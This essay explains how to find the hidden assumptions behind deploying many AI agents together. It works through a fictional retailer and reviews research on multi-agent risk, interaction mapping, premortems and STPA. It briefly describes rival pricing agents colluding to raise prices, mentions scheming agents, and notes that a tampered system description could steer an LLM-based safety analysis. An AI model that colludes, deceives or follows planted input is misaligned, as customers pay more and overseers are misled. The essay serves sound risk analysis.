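# Unstated coexistence assumptions in plans for deploying many AI agents at once

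## What planners take for granted when many agents run together

An agent is software that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without a person approving each step. Examples include trading programs, self-driving cars, and the language-model agents that companies use to write code, answer customers and process insurance claims. An agent's owner is the person or organisation it acts for, and who can change or stop it. Many owners now run several agents at once, often alongside other people's agents, so the result depends partly on how the agents affect one another. A coexistence assumption is something that must be true about those effects for a deployment plan to work.

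Agents can affect one another without exchanging messages, so leaving connections between them out of a plan does not keep them apart. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) count any channel through which one agent influences another, including a file that both read and write. When they consulted companies in mid-2026, they had not yet seen one deliberately connect agents across several business functions, but agents working for different employees could still affect each other through shared documents, calendars and codebases.

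Plans for deploying many agents at once rely mainly on three assumptions about how the agents will coexist. A fictional retailer with made-up figures illustrates them. It uses four agents to set prices, reorder stock, grant refunds and manage cash.

Non-interference is the assumption that an agent does its job as well alongside other agents as it does alone. The retailer's reordering agent forecasts demand from last month's sales and, running alone, keeps 97% of products in stock. Once the pricing agent starts changing prices every hour, last month's sales no longer predict next week's well, and the share in stock drops to 88%.

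Shared meaning, which researchers also call a shared ontology, is the assumption that agents use the same categories and the same terms for them. Suppose a retailer's refunds agent marks a returned coat "available" when the parcel reaches the warehouse, but its reordering agent takes "available" to mean fit to sell. If forty returned coats are damaged, the reordering agent counts them as stock and doesn't order replacements.

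Compatible priorities is the assumption that all the agents can meet their goals at once, or that someone has decided which goal takes priority. The cash agent must keep £200,000 in the bank, but the reordering agent must fill the shelves before a holiday, which would leave £150,000. Both agents work correctly and use every term the same way, but they can't both meet their goals, and nobody has decided which goal takes priority.

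Keeping the three separate is useful because they need different fixes. A shared dictionary of stock terms would solve the coat problem but not the cash problem, which needs a decision from the owner that engineering can't replace.

### Adding up the approvals

Even careful planners can make this assumption. Suppose each of the retailer's teams tests its own agent thoroughly. The pricing team uses last year's sales, the refunds team uses old complaints, and so on. All four agents pass, a manager approves each one, and the deployment plan lists the four approvals. Everyone who reads the list takes it as approval of the whole system. Yet four agents form six pairs, four trios and one full set, so eleven combinations remain untested. Treating the separate approvals as approval of the whole assumes that the agents won't interfere with one another, but the plan never states this assumption, so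 reviewers have no statement to question.

It is common to treat a group of agents as approved because each one was approved separately. Hammond, Chan and colleagues wrote in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) that developers build and test today's AI systems in isolation even though those systems will soon interact. Eighteen months later, Reid and colleagues still listed the problem among the ways governance fails inside a single company, because agents that each pass their own evaluation can fail as a system. They add that such failures often need time to emerge and spread, so question-and-answer tests will generally miss them. They propose assembling all the agents, configured as for real use, in a controlled environment and letting them interact over many rounds. This takes a lot of work because the number of possible states multiplies with each added agent, and testers have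 to repeat every run since two runs from the same starting point can end differently. Adding up separate approvals takes much less work, which probably explains much of its appeal.

Software engineers ran into the same problem long before language models. In *Architectural Mismatch*, Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom (1995) describe their attempt at Carnegie Mellon University to build Aesop, a system that generates design tools for software architects. They combined four existing packages: a database, a graphical interface toolkit, a mechanism for broadcasting events between tools and a code generator for calls between programs. They chose carefully. Several projects had already used each package, the source code was available, and everything ran on their machines. They estimated six months and one person-year of work, but it took two years and nearly five person-years, and the result was huge,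 slow and hard to maintain.

Each package ran properly in the team's first tests, but problems appeared when the packages were combined. Three of the four had their own event loop, the code that waits for something to happen and decides what runs next, and the designers of each had written it as though it would be the only one. The team had to take one loop apart and rewrite it to check for another's events, and never found time to adapt the third. The database treated all simultaneous activity by different tools as conflict and blocked it, but Aesop's tools were supposed to pass work to one another. Without a change, cooperating tools would have either locked each other out permanently or corrupted the data, so the team wrote a new transaction manager on top of the database. One package passed messages as plain text and another as C data structures, and translating between them on every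 database call became the system's worst bottleneck.

Garlan and colleagues insisted that the packages' creators were "neither lazy, stupid, nor malicious". They traced nearly all of their own difficulties to conflicting assumptions built into the packages about their surroundings. Designers almost never documented these assumptions and, at the time, had no vocabulary for doing so. The researchers' first recommendation was to make such assumptions explicit. They expected this to let designers find mismatches early, while changing course is still easy, but not to remove them.

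This is one team's account of one project, so it doesn't establish how often such problems occur, but it does show that careful selection and good individual test results are not enough. Fourteen years later, in a sequel also titled *Architectural Mismatch*, Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom (2009) credited common standards and open-source practice with preventing many mismatches, but judged that architectural documentation in practice "remains impoverished at best". They also identified a problem the original project had not faced. Systems had begun to reconfigure themselves while running, so a mismatch could now appear after release, when nobody was looking for it.

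### When the surroundings respond

The packages in Aesop stayed the same while the team worked on them, but agents, and the people and firms around them, may change what they do because a new agent has arrived. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) is about that possibility. It is a position paper, so it argues for a view and uses other people's findings as support. It uses "solipsistic" to describe an approach to AI design that treats everything outside the system as a fixed source of feedback.

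They find three unstated assumptions in the usual way of developing AI. Exogeneity means that the environment does not depend on what the agent does. Stationarity means that the data the agent meets in use resemble its training and test data. Singleton framing treats the system as the only one that acts and everyone else as a pattern for it to predict. The retailer's pricing test makes all three assumptions. A price cut by the agent today cannot change last year's sales records, the team expects next year to look like last year, and the rival shop across the road appears in the data only as a past influence on demand.

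From this Trivedi and colleagues derive what they call the train-test-deploy gap: the systematic difference between how well an agent performs on historical data and how well it performs once others have responded to it. In symbols,

Gap(π) = J_train(π) − J_deploy(π)

Here π is the agent's policy, its rule for choosing an action in each situation, and J is the total reward expected from following it, with later rewards counting for less. J_train is calculated under the conditions in the historical record, and J_deploy under those that arise when people, institutions and other software adapt to π. A positive gap means the agent does worse in use than in testing. If the pricing agent earns £10,000 a week on last year's data and £7,000 after the rival shop learns to match its discounts, the gap is £3,000 a week.

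They also argue that the gap can widen as the agent improves. An agent that exploits a pattern in other people's behaviour gives them a reason to change it, and the more it exploits the pattern, the stronger that reason becomes. They derive conditions under which extra training raises J_train while lowering J_deploy: the others respond in their own best interest, their responses hurt the agent, and the harm outweighs the direct improvement. The derivation is sound, but it applies only where those conditions hold, which an owner can find out only by measuring.

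Trivedi and colleagues doubt that a developer could predict the responses to a large new deployment and train for them, because the deployment creates situations with no historical record, others may react to the prediction itself, and the possible combinations of behaviour quickly become too many to model. They also doubt that competition will solve the problem by leading users and regulators to drop systems that cooperate badly. They argue that selection favours cooperation only when the same identifiable parties meet repeatedly, can punish one another, and have time to do so before the damage mounts up. Much AI deployment lacks those conditions. Their case is strongest for agents that deal with strangers in a market. It is much weaker inside a single company, where the same four agents meet every day and the owner knows which is which. The owner also doesn't need to predict how the agents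 will respond to one another, because it can run them together and observe the results.

The formula also leaves out some of what a planner has to worry about, because it measures only losses that come from other actors adapting. Nothing in Aesop adapted, yet the packages still interfered with each other. Two agents that draw on one budget can also interfere with each other without either changing its behaviour. Asking "who will respond to this agent?" is useful, but it will not uncover every coexistence assumption in a plan.

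### Who is in a position to test

Whether an owner can run the agents together and observe what happens depends on whose agents they are. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

Under what Reid and colleagues call singular governance, one organisation governs every agent, even if an outside vendor supplies some of them. That organisation can test everything, including each agent's solo baseline, which is how well it does a task when running alone. It can then compare the baseline with a joint run, in which the agents run at the same time in the same environment. Reid and colleagues suggest starting with few agents and few permitted actions, then adding more as confidence grows. Along the way, they suggest deliberately introducing faults, such as making one agent unavailable or corrupting what it passes on, to learn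 whether the other agents contain the fault or amplify it. If the retailer does own all the agents involved, it has no good reason not to test whether they interfere with one another.

Under federated governance, several owners have agreed on rules, as sellers do when they join an online marketplace. No owner can inspect a competitor's agent or copy it into a private test, so testing the real agents together requires the rules to oblige everyone to take part and the marketplace to provide a place to run the test. Otherwise, an owner can build stand-ins for the other agents, perhaps from copies of its own, but the results will be only as good as its guesses about how the other owners built theirs.

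Open environments have no common authority. An owner may not know whose agent it is dealing with, or even that it is dealing with an agent. A single trial can prove that a counterparty is able to do something, but if the counterparty has a reason to hide the ability, no number of well-behaved trials can rule it out. Test results also become outdated as the population of agents changes. An owner can still test its own agent by attacking it and watch for drift from its earlier behaviour, but it cannot verify an assumption about everybody else. A sensible plan therefore relies on fewer such assumptions, for instance by limiting what the owner's agent can do.

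Planners can easily put a system in the wrong category. Reid and colleagues warn that customers may now send agents to services that companies designed for humans. If shoppers' assistants start filing refund claims with the retailer, its system of four would include agents that it neither owns nor chose. The assumption that the retailer controls all the agents, which is also a coexistence assumption, would then be false.

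### Failures to cooperate, and cooperation nobody wanted

Hammond and colleagues classify failures in groups of agents by the agents' goals and whether cooperation is wanted. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal, and conflict is the same failure among agents with different goals. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, such as between competitors in a market.

Agents usually miscoordinate when shared meaning breaks down, and much the same happens when they follow different conventions. In a small experiment, Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on an Indian rule of pulling over to the left. Placed in the same simulated scenes, the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, whereas models without special training failed in 2 of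 40. The model has long been superseded, so the exact rates matter little, but the experiment shows that specialised training can cause miscoordination even when either rule would work well if everyone followed it. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as agents get better at communicating and at modelling one another, except where they have no time or no channel to communicate. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, which more capable agents may make worse.

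When agents' priorities turn out to be incompatible, the failure mostly counts as conflict. Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" for outcomes that could be improved for one agent without making any other worse off. The retailer's shortage of money is not yet conflict in this sense, since any choice between more stock and more cash leaves one agent worse off. It becomes conflict if the reordering agent pays non-refundable deposits and the cash agent then cancels the orders. The retailer then has less stock and less cash, and both agents are further from their goals than they needed to be.

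Agents can spoil one another's work whether their goals agree or conflict, so the assumption of non-interference does not correspond to any single one of the three types of failure. Sometimes the cause is incompetence, which Hammond and colleagues treat separately from all three.

Collusion can happen even when all three assumptions hold. Suppose the retailer's pricing agent and its rival's both learn that price cuts only provoke more price cuts, and both settle on a high price. Each agent does its job at least as well as it would alone, both interpret a price in the same way, and both reach their profit targets, but customers pay more. A plan for agents that operate in a market therefore needs to state a fourth assumption, that agents whose owners ought to compete will not end up cooperating.

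## Listing the agents and what they share

Finding coexistence assumptions starts with listing the agents and the resources they share. A shared resource is anything that two or more agents use or change, such as a file, a budget, a queue, a person's time or a market. An interaction map presents this list as a table, with a row for each agent and a column for each shared resource. A cell contains "read" if the agent bases decisions on the resource, "change" if its actions alter it, and "wait" if the agent can't continue until the resource is free.

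For the fictional retailer, the map looks like this:

| | Sales records | Stock records | Supplier orders | Bank account | Finance clerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing agent | read, change | – | – | – | – |
| Reordering agent | read | read | change | change | wait |
| Refunds agent | – | change | – | change | wait |
| Cash agent | – | – | change | read | – |

The table includes the clerk because large orders and large refunds both need a person's approval. It has no column for prices because only one of the four agents uses them.

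The pricing agent's cell needs "change" as well as "read". The agent can't edit the sales records, but it changes what customers buy, which was enough to spoil the reordering agent's forecasts. A planner who filled in the table from the software's access permissions would miss this.

Indirect effects can be traced indefinitely. Prices also affect takings, which affect the bank account. A workable rule is to enter an indirect effect only if it could change another agent's decision. The retailer leaves the pricing agent's bank cell blank because the agent's price rises and cuts have roughly cancelled out in each week's takings. Someone would have to fill in that cell before a clearance sale.

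### Choosing what to test together

A group of k agents contains k(k − 1)/2 pairs. A team could test the retailer's six pairs one by one, but 40 agents form 780 pairs, which would take about three years to test at one pair per working day. The agents would have changed long before the end. Those 40 agents also form 9,880 groups of three.

The map reduces the number of pairs to test. A pair needs a test if both agents appear in the column for a resource that at least one of them changes or that both wait for. Agents that only read the same record normally don't interfere with each other. By this rule, the retailer can skip the pricing agent's pairings with the refunds agent and the cash agent, and test the other four pairs.

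It should also read down each column, because some failures need more than two agents. Suppose the bank account holds £230,000, the reordering agent is due to pay a £20,000 deposit, and the refunds agent is due to pay customers £15,000. Either payment alone leaves more than the £200,000 minimum that the cash agent must maintain, so a test of the cash agent with either of the others passes. A test of the reordering and refunds agents together also passes, since neither has to maintain a minimum balance. When all three run at once, the balance falls to £195,000.

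The map saves more testing when fewer agents share each resource. If 40 agents form ten groups of four and each group keeps its resources to itself, only the 60 pairs within groups need testing. If all 40 draw on one budget, all 780 pairs need testing, and splitting the budget may be less work.

### A map checked against coding agents

This kind of sharing is common in public code repositories. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code that stays open until someone accepts or closes it. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) covers 33,596 pull requests that five coding-agent products wrote between December 2024 and July 2025. Of these, 26,691 (79%) were open at the same time as another agent-written pull request in the same repository.

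Overlaps occurred in 1,129 of the 2,807 repositories, or 40%. Many of the others had only one agent-written pull request, so overlap was impossible. Among the 1,574 repositories with at least two, 72% had some overlap. Ten repositories accounted for 91% of all overlapping pairs.

Only 2,896 of the 580,913 overlapping pairs of pull requests came from different products, although Xu and colleagues note that this may partly reflect how the data was collected. A pull request can stay open for days after the agent has finished, so these figures count changes that may have to fit together, rather than agents working at the same time.

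A follow-up study by Subramanian, Xu and Karthik (2026), *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents*, examined which files each agent had changed. Only 7.38% of 577,045 overlapping pairs had a file in common, so a planner who used files as the columns of a map would test about one pair in fourteen. Some of those tests would be of little use, because a third of those pairs shared only documentation, configuration and similar material.

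Such a map would also miss many conflicts. The researchers merged 715 pairs of changes and found conflicts in 167, but in 79 of those the agents had not changed any of the same files. This happens because the list of changed files shows what an agent altered since taking its copy of the project, while Git, the software that merges the changes, compares both agents' versions with the last version they had in common. That version may be older, so one agent's copy may contain other people's edits that the other lacks.

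To check this explanation, the researchers tried to reapply only the agents' own changes to a common starting version. This worked for 48 of the 79 pairs, and all 48 then merged cleanly. Checking for overlap in everything that had changed since the common version, not just in the agents' own edits, caught 95% of conflicts in repositories held back for testing. The researchers had deliberately included many pairs from different products, so 79 in 167 is not the rate for GitHub as a whole. The results do show that a map needs to record which version of a resource each agent starts from. If the retailer's reordering agent works from a copy of the stock records made at midnight, its row should record that.

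A list of shared files can also miss duplicated work. Among 6,945 pairs of pull requests with nearly identical titles, 80% had no file in common. Two agents that have taken on the same job share a to-do list, so the to-do list needs its own column.

Planners don't need a map when they can test every pair quickly. A trial merge typically took 0.02 seconds, so checking 780 pairs would take about 16 seconds, and Subramanian and colleagues advise checking every pair when the test is that quick. But a trial merge only shows whether the text fits together. Planners need a map for tests that take much longer, such as a joint run over many simulated weeks.

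### How many agents companies run

Official statistics don't yet show how many agents a typical company has. The ONS, the UK's national statistics office, found in June 2026 that about 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used some form of AI, but it did not count agents separately. In the United States, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI of any kind in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026. When Technopolis Group, a research consultancy, helped survey 3,500 UK businesses for the government in early 2025, agents were the least used type of AI among businesses that had adopted any.

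Academic work has concentrated on how teams build agents and make them reliable, rather than on which agents are running and what they share. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), for example, describes these practices using 20 interviews and a survey of 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had agents in use.

The available counts come from vendors. Jitterbit (2026), which sells software for connecting business systems, reports an average of 28 agents per company, with respondents expecting 40 by the end of the year. If those figures are right, the average company would go from 378 possible pairs of agents to 780. Jitterbit surveyed more than 1,500 IT decision-makers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Brazil, but their companies had all begun using AI, and a few heavy users can raise an average.

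Respondents may also use "agent" loosely. In ChapsVision's *The State of Enterprise Agentic AI in 2026* (2026), another software vendor's survey, 51% said they had agents in production, but only 24% had deployed anything that met the vendor's definition. The average of 28 probably includes plenty of software that never chooses its own actions.

Few companies keep a current list of their agents. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, found that 21% of organisations had an inventory that updated in real time. Another 32% had less current records, 32% planned to build an inventory within a year, 8% had none, and 9% were unsure. Its partner in the survey, Strata, sells software for managing digital identities and so benefits if companies worry about untracked agents. In a later survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), 82% of organisations reported unknown agents on their systems. Many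 agents also keep their permissions long after anyone needs them, so a map should include agents that a company believes it has retired.

Responsibility is split too. According to Strata (2026), security departments own agents at 39% of organisations, IT departments at 32% and AI teams at 13%. But a department that manages logins may not know what an agent is for or be able to change its goal, so the map is more useful if each row lists a person who can stop that agent rather than a department.

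### What an inventory leaves out

A complete inventory of a company's own agents still leaves out those of its customers, suppliers and competitors. Reid and colleagues expect company agents to meet these increasingly often as other organisations deploy their own. Once the retailer adds a row for its rival's pricing agent, it also needs a column for prices, which are then a shared resource. It can't list every shopper's assistant by name, but one row for all of them would show that they read prices and join the queue for refunds.

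Employees may also start agents themselves. The Census Bureau researchers found that workers sometimes use AI when their firm has not formally adopted it. An inventory based on the company's software purchases would miss these agents.

Shared credentials can make several agents look like one. In the survey that produced the inventory figures, Strata also found that 35% of organisations used shared service accounts for agents. If the refunds and reordering agents log in through one account, the access log can't show which of them altered a stock record, so a planner can't use it to reconstruct their rows. The account is also a shared resource, since blocking it to stop one agent stops both. Agents that inherit an employee's permissions cause a similar problem, because their actions may appear under the employee's name. David Goldschlag, chief executive of the security vendor Aembit, described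 both practices when presenting a Cloud Security Alliance survey that Aembit had paid for.

Agents with separate accounts may still depend on the same model provider. If all four of the retailer's agents use one language model, an outage stops them all, and a flaw in the model could cause similar mistakes in all of them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends testing across deployments that share models, tools or infrastructure. On the map, a column for the provider would have an entry in every row, so every pair of agents would again need testing. It makes more sense to test the shared model separately, for instance by cutting it off and watching all the agents at once.

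Human reviewers are easy to leave off a list of what agents share because plans usually present them as a safeguard. Suppose the retailer's finance clerk can handle 60 approvals a day, and the refunds agent sends 40 while the reordering agent sends 30. Each team would find in its own test that the clerk keeps up, but with both agents running, the backlog grows by ten cases a day and reaches 100 after two working weeks. Robotaxis can overload the people who help them in the same way. If the clerk clears the backlog by approving cases without reading them, the review no longer works as a safeguard.

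Planners can also leave out a column because they believe each agent has its own copy of a resource. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes how, in 2026, agents met through infrastructure that their operators had not treated as shared.

### Evidence of failures in use

In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment backed by more than 30 countries, noted that errors can spread between agents and that agents with the same underlying model or tools may fail together. It added that empirical evidence of such failures in deployed systems "remains limited".

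More evidence has appeared since. The incidents that Anderson discusses show that agents can influence one another in ways their operators did not intend, though some took place during testing. The figures from GitHub show that agents' work overlaps on a large scale in real projects, and that some of it conflicts. In August, Anthropic published experiments on agents with contradictory objectives, and said that a behaviour seen in real deployment had inspired the work. In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), the company also acknowledged considerable uncertainty about how agents will interact at scale.

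None of this shows how often agents in ordinary company use make one another fail. The Cloud Security Alliance's later survey found that 65% of organisations had experienced an agent-related incident in the previous year, but that total can include mistakes by a single agent working alone. To separate those mistakes from failures that agents cause in one another, companies would need to record which other agents were active when something went wrong and what each had done. In the survey with Strata, only 28% of organisations could reliably trace an agent's actions to a person or system across all their environments.

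## Finding the assumptions a plan leaves out

An interaction map shows where agents can affect one another, but not what must be true there for the plan to work. The retailer's map shows that two agents share the stock records, but leaves out that the plan works only if both use "available" in the same way. It is hard for the plan's own writers to find such assumptions, because people easily mistake an assumption for a fact when they didn't notice making it. Management researchers, military planners, psychologists and safety engineers have each developed a method for finding unstated assumptions.

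### Debating the plan, or reading it closely

Strategic Assumption Surfacing and Testing (SAST) sets groups with different views against one another. Richard Mason and Ian Mitroff described it in their 1981 book *Challenging Strategic Planning Assumptions*. *Strategic Assumptions Surfacing and Testing*, a summary from the University of Cambridge's Institute for Manufacturing, divides the method into five phases. The organiser first forms groups of six to eight people who get on with each other, making the groups as different as possible in knowledge and outlook. Each group then meets separately and lists what the plan assumes, often by going through everyone with a stake in it. For each assumption, the group asks whether it would matter if the opposite were true. It drops the assumptions for which it wouldn't and places the rest on a grid by importance and certainty.

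In the fourth phase, the groups meet and a spokesperson for each presents its grid. The others may ask only for clarification until all have finished, and then the groups debate. Assumptions that everyone accepts become premises of the plan, and any still in dispute at the end of the fifth phase become research questions. The participants leave with a ranked list of open questions, a note of what the organisation knows about each, and a plan for finding out more.

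Three such groups would take 18 to 24 people away from their work for several meetings. The method's grid also has a weakness. Assumptions that look both important and certain become the plan's "bedrock", while research goes to the uncertain ones. A coexistence assumption that nobody has doubted might never be written down, and if it were, it would count as bedrock.

Mason argued in *A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning* (1969) that a good technique should expose a plan's assumptions and suggest better ones. He tried structured debate on corporate planning. A field trial like that can show that debate exposes assumptions, but not how many of them an ordinary review would have missed.

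Assumption-Based Planning, which the American research institute RAND developed for the US Army, needs fewer people. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) defines an assumption as a claim about the future that a plan rests on, and calls it important if the plan would have to change significantly were the claim false. Analysts read the plan and the papers behind it, interview the people who wrote it, and look for sentences that record a choice. "We will stress offensive operations" is useful because an army could sensibly choose otherwise, so the choice must depend on something the army expects about the world. "We will produce the highest quality soldiers" is much less useful, since hardly any army would aim for the opposite. In the retailer's plan, "change prices every hour" is a choice that makes sense only if the other agents can keep up.

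The analysts then ask which plausible events within the planning period would make each important assumption false. For each assumption that could fail, they pick warning signs to watch for, actions that would help keep it true, and preparations in case it fails anyway.

When Dewar and colleagues applied assumption-based planning to a draft of Army doctrine, they found 23 assumptions, 15 stated in the documents and eight implicit. Of the nine they published as examples, they judged only the implicit ones arguably important. Dewar reports in his 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning* that a typical application turns up at least one or two implicit assumptions that the plan depends on and that events could plausibly overturn. Some of the most critical came from showing the list to outsiders with a note saying that these were all the assumptions the team could think of. A newcomer then often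 adds something obvious.

In the Army work, the team looked mainly at conditions the Army could not control. That approach would cover a rival's pricing agent, but an owner who copies it may overlook its own agents because it does control them. The evidence that the method works is also thin, as Dewar and colleagues admitted. They wrote that nothing done in the short term could prove its worth, and that even following one plan for years would prove little without a competing plan for comparison. They settled for asking whether planners found it useful, but planners might say yes even if a careful colleague would have found the same assumptions without the method.

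### Imagining that the plan has failed

A premortem is much quicker. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes a procedure in which the leader briefs the team on the plan, then announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down every reason they can think of for the failure, especially those they would normally keep quiet about. They take turns reading out one reason each until the leader has recorded them all, and the project manager later uses the list to strengthen the plan.

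At one session on software for planning military air campaigns, someone who had said nothing in a long kickoff meeting warned that an algorithm would take hours to run on some laptops in the field. Its developers already had a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

McDermott (2023), who once worked for Klein, says that a premortem can take less than 30 minutes. The premortem produces reasons for failure, which someone still has to turn into assumptions. For example, the reason "we ran out of coats because prices kept moving" becomes the assumption "the reordering agent can forecast demand while prices change every hour".

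Klein supports the method with a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. As Collins explains in *The premortem*, people who imagined that an event had definitely happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who imagined that it might, but the researchers didn't assess the quality of those reasons. The experiment therefore doesn't support Klein's claim that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability "to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%".

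Gallop later provided better evidence in *How to Catch a Black Swan* by comparing premortems with brainstorming. Collins reports that 101 experienced programme managers and engineers worked in teams of four to six, and each team had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new type of fuse to a torpedo. Experts scored the results without knowing which technique each team had used. The premortem teams found significantly more risks that were both creative and plausible. They were also better at spotting serious problems that planners had missed in the real project behind the scenario. Brainstorming is a reasonable stand-in for an ordinary review meeting, so this is probably the most direct evidence that any of the four methods finds more than ordinary review does.

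Several other studies measured confidence instead. In one that Collins describes, 178 students assessed a plan for a lockdown during a flu outbreak, and the premortem reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) found a similar drop among 53 students, and among another 43 it found no difference between working alone and working in a group. Lower confidence may lead a team to look harder for problems in its plan, but it doesn't show that the team has found any.

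EFCOG, a group of contractors that run US Department of Energy sites, reviewed 39 premortems from nearly eight years at the Savannah River nuclear site and strongly endorsed them. It chose the topic because premortems already had a good reputation there, so its sample may overstate their value.

Premortems may also lead people to overlook their own mistakes. Gandhi (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, reports three studies and a pilot with 2,345 participants, who predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Those who imagined failing were more likely to blame things outside their control, such as luck or the weather, especially compared with people who imagined succeeding. They were no more likely to act to improve their results. These were individuals thinking about personal outcomes, but a deployment team could easily do the same and blame customers or the model provider.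 The leader can make this harder by including in the imagined scenario that each agent had passed its own tests and that nothing unusual had happened outside the company.

Miller and Rosenblum (2017), writing about national security planning, worry that news of a premortem will leak or that participants will use the exercise to water down a plan, so they have run theirs quietly, without a written record. That wouldn't work for an agent deployment, because the testers need that record.

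### Following each agent's actions

Safety engineers start from the system rather than from people's opinions of it. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a way of finding accidents that can happen even when no part fails. In one example, a car rental company on the coast of Washington state had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled them if they moved with the engine off. The ferries and the devices both worked as designed, but when the cars travelled by ferry, the boat's movement set off the device, and the disabled cars blocked the ferries until tow trucks arrived.

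Leveson and Thomas say that examining parts separately works only if the parts operate independently, each part behaves the same alone as in the whole, there are no feedback loops or other indirect effects, and interactions can be studied in pairs. All four conditions are coexistence assumptions. Any plan that approves agents separately and then combines the approvals makes them, so a planner can list them before doing any analysis.

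STPA itself has four steps:

1. Name the losses to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, with the actions each controller can take and the feedback it receives.
3. For each action, ask when it would be dangerous to take it, to leave it out, to take it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue too long.
4. Work out why a controller would do that.

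A controller that takes a dangerous action often does so because it has wrong information about its surroundings. The Mars Polar Lander's software registered signals from its unfolding legs as a landing and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. STPA produces a list of dangerous actions, the circumstances that would cause them, and requirements to prevent them.

The third step normally examines one controller at a time. Kopeikin's 2024 MIT doctoral thesis, *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, extends it to combinations of controllers. The extension, STPA-Teaming, searches for gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority. The number of combinations grows quickly. If four agents can each take or not take two possible actions, there are 2⁸ = 256 combinations, even ignoring timing. Kopeikin keeps the work manageable with an algorithm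 that groups combinations at a more abstract level. In a case study of piloted and unpiloted aircraft working together, STPA-Teaming found causes of accidents that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026) applies a related extension, STPA-Coordination, to drone swarms.

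Leveson and Thomas, who helped develop the basic method, claim that in every comparison it found everything the older hazard analyses found and much more, at far lower cost. For details, they refer readers to workshop presentations. The comparisons were with other formal hazard analyses, not with the ordinary plan review that most companies would otherwise rely on.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) instead describes cost as the main obstacle to using the method. Thomas (2024) says that people need training and practice with a qualified instructor to become proficient. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal version of the last step, partly because newcomers can get stuck on it and partly to help reviewers find gaps.

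Language models can do some of this work. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that the models completed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) tasks with high accuracy. But people still need to check the output. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applied STPA to such a tool, and one hazard it identified was that a tampered system description could steer the analysis.

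STPA misses whatever the analysts leave out of the first two steps. If they draw only the retailer's own agents, they won't consider the rival's pricing agent. If they list only losses to the retailer, they will miss collusion, because customers bear the cost.

### A checklist for language-model agents

None of these methods was designed for language-model agents, but Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, offer guidance for organisations that control all the agents involved. They describe six ways such systems fail:

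- One agent's unreliable work spreads to others.
- Agents misunderstand each other, lose information or get stuck in conversational loops.
- Agents built on similar models share the same weaknesses.
- Agents reinforce each other's errors instead of checking them independently.
- An agent wrongly judges what another knows, wants or will do.
- Agents that each pursue a sensible goal produce a poor result together.

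A planner can turn each failure on the list into a question about the plan, which takes little time once the other searches are done. The list is weaker on outside dangers because it omits open markets and other owners' agents. It also barely covers deception, because Reid and colleagues thought that in 2025 most organisations had more to fear from unreliable agents than from scheming ones.

They recommend testing in stages, from simulation to deployment, that gradually increase exposure to possible harm. Testers should combine simulations with records of real behaviour, comparisons against suitable baselines, and deliberate attempts to make the system fail. The science of how language models behave is too immature for any single test to settle much, so confidence has to come from different kinds of evidence that agree. Testing in stages also gives the owner a chance to discover assumptions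 that nobody identified in meetings.

### The retailer's list

Suppose the fictional retailer is still writing its plan. It holds a one-hour premortem with the four team leads, the warehouse manager and the finance clerk. Separately, two engineers who know STPA spend three weeks on an analysis with Kopeikin's extension. A manager then checks the combined list against the six failures. Everyone agrees on two scores from 1 to 5 for each assumption, one for how much the plan depends on it and one for how uncertain it is, and the manager multiplies them.

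| Assumption | Found by | Dependence | Uncertainty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reordering agent forecasts demand well while prices change every hour | Both | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Orders and refunds together leave at least £200,000 in the bank | Both | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| The reordering agent knows when the cash agent cancels an order | STPA | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| All agents use "available" to mean fit to sell | Both | 4 | 3 | 12 |
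| The clerk can review everything the agents send | Both | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| The rival doesn't quickly match price cuts | Premortem | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Agents that use the same language model don't all make the same mistake at once | Checklist | 3 | 2 | 6 |

The engineers found the problem with cancelled orders by asking when cancelling one would do harm. The reordering agent keeps its own tally of goods on the way and never checks the order records, so its cell in the interaction map contains "change" but not "read". If the cash agent cancels an order for 300 coats, the reordering agent still counts them as on the way and doesn't order more. Nobody at the premortem thought of this, because each team knew only its own agent's rules. The engineers missed the rival because their map included only the retailer's agents.

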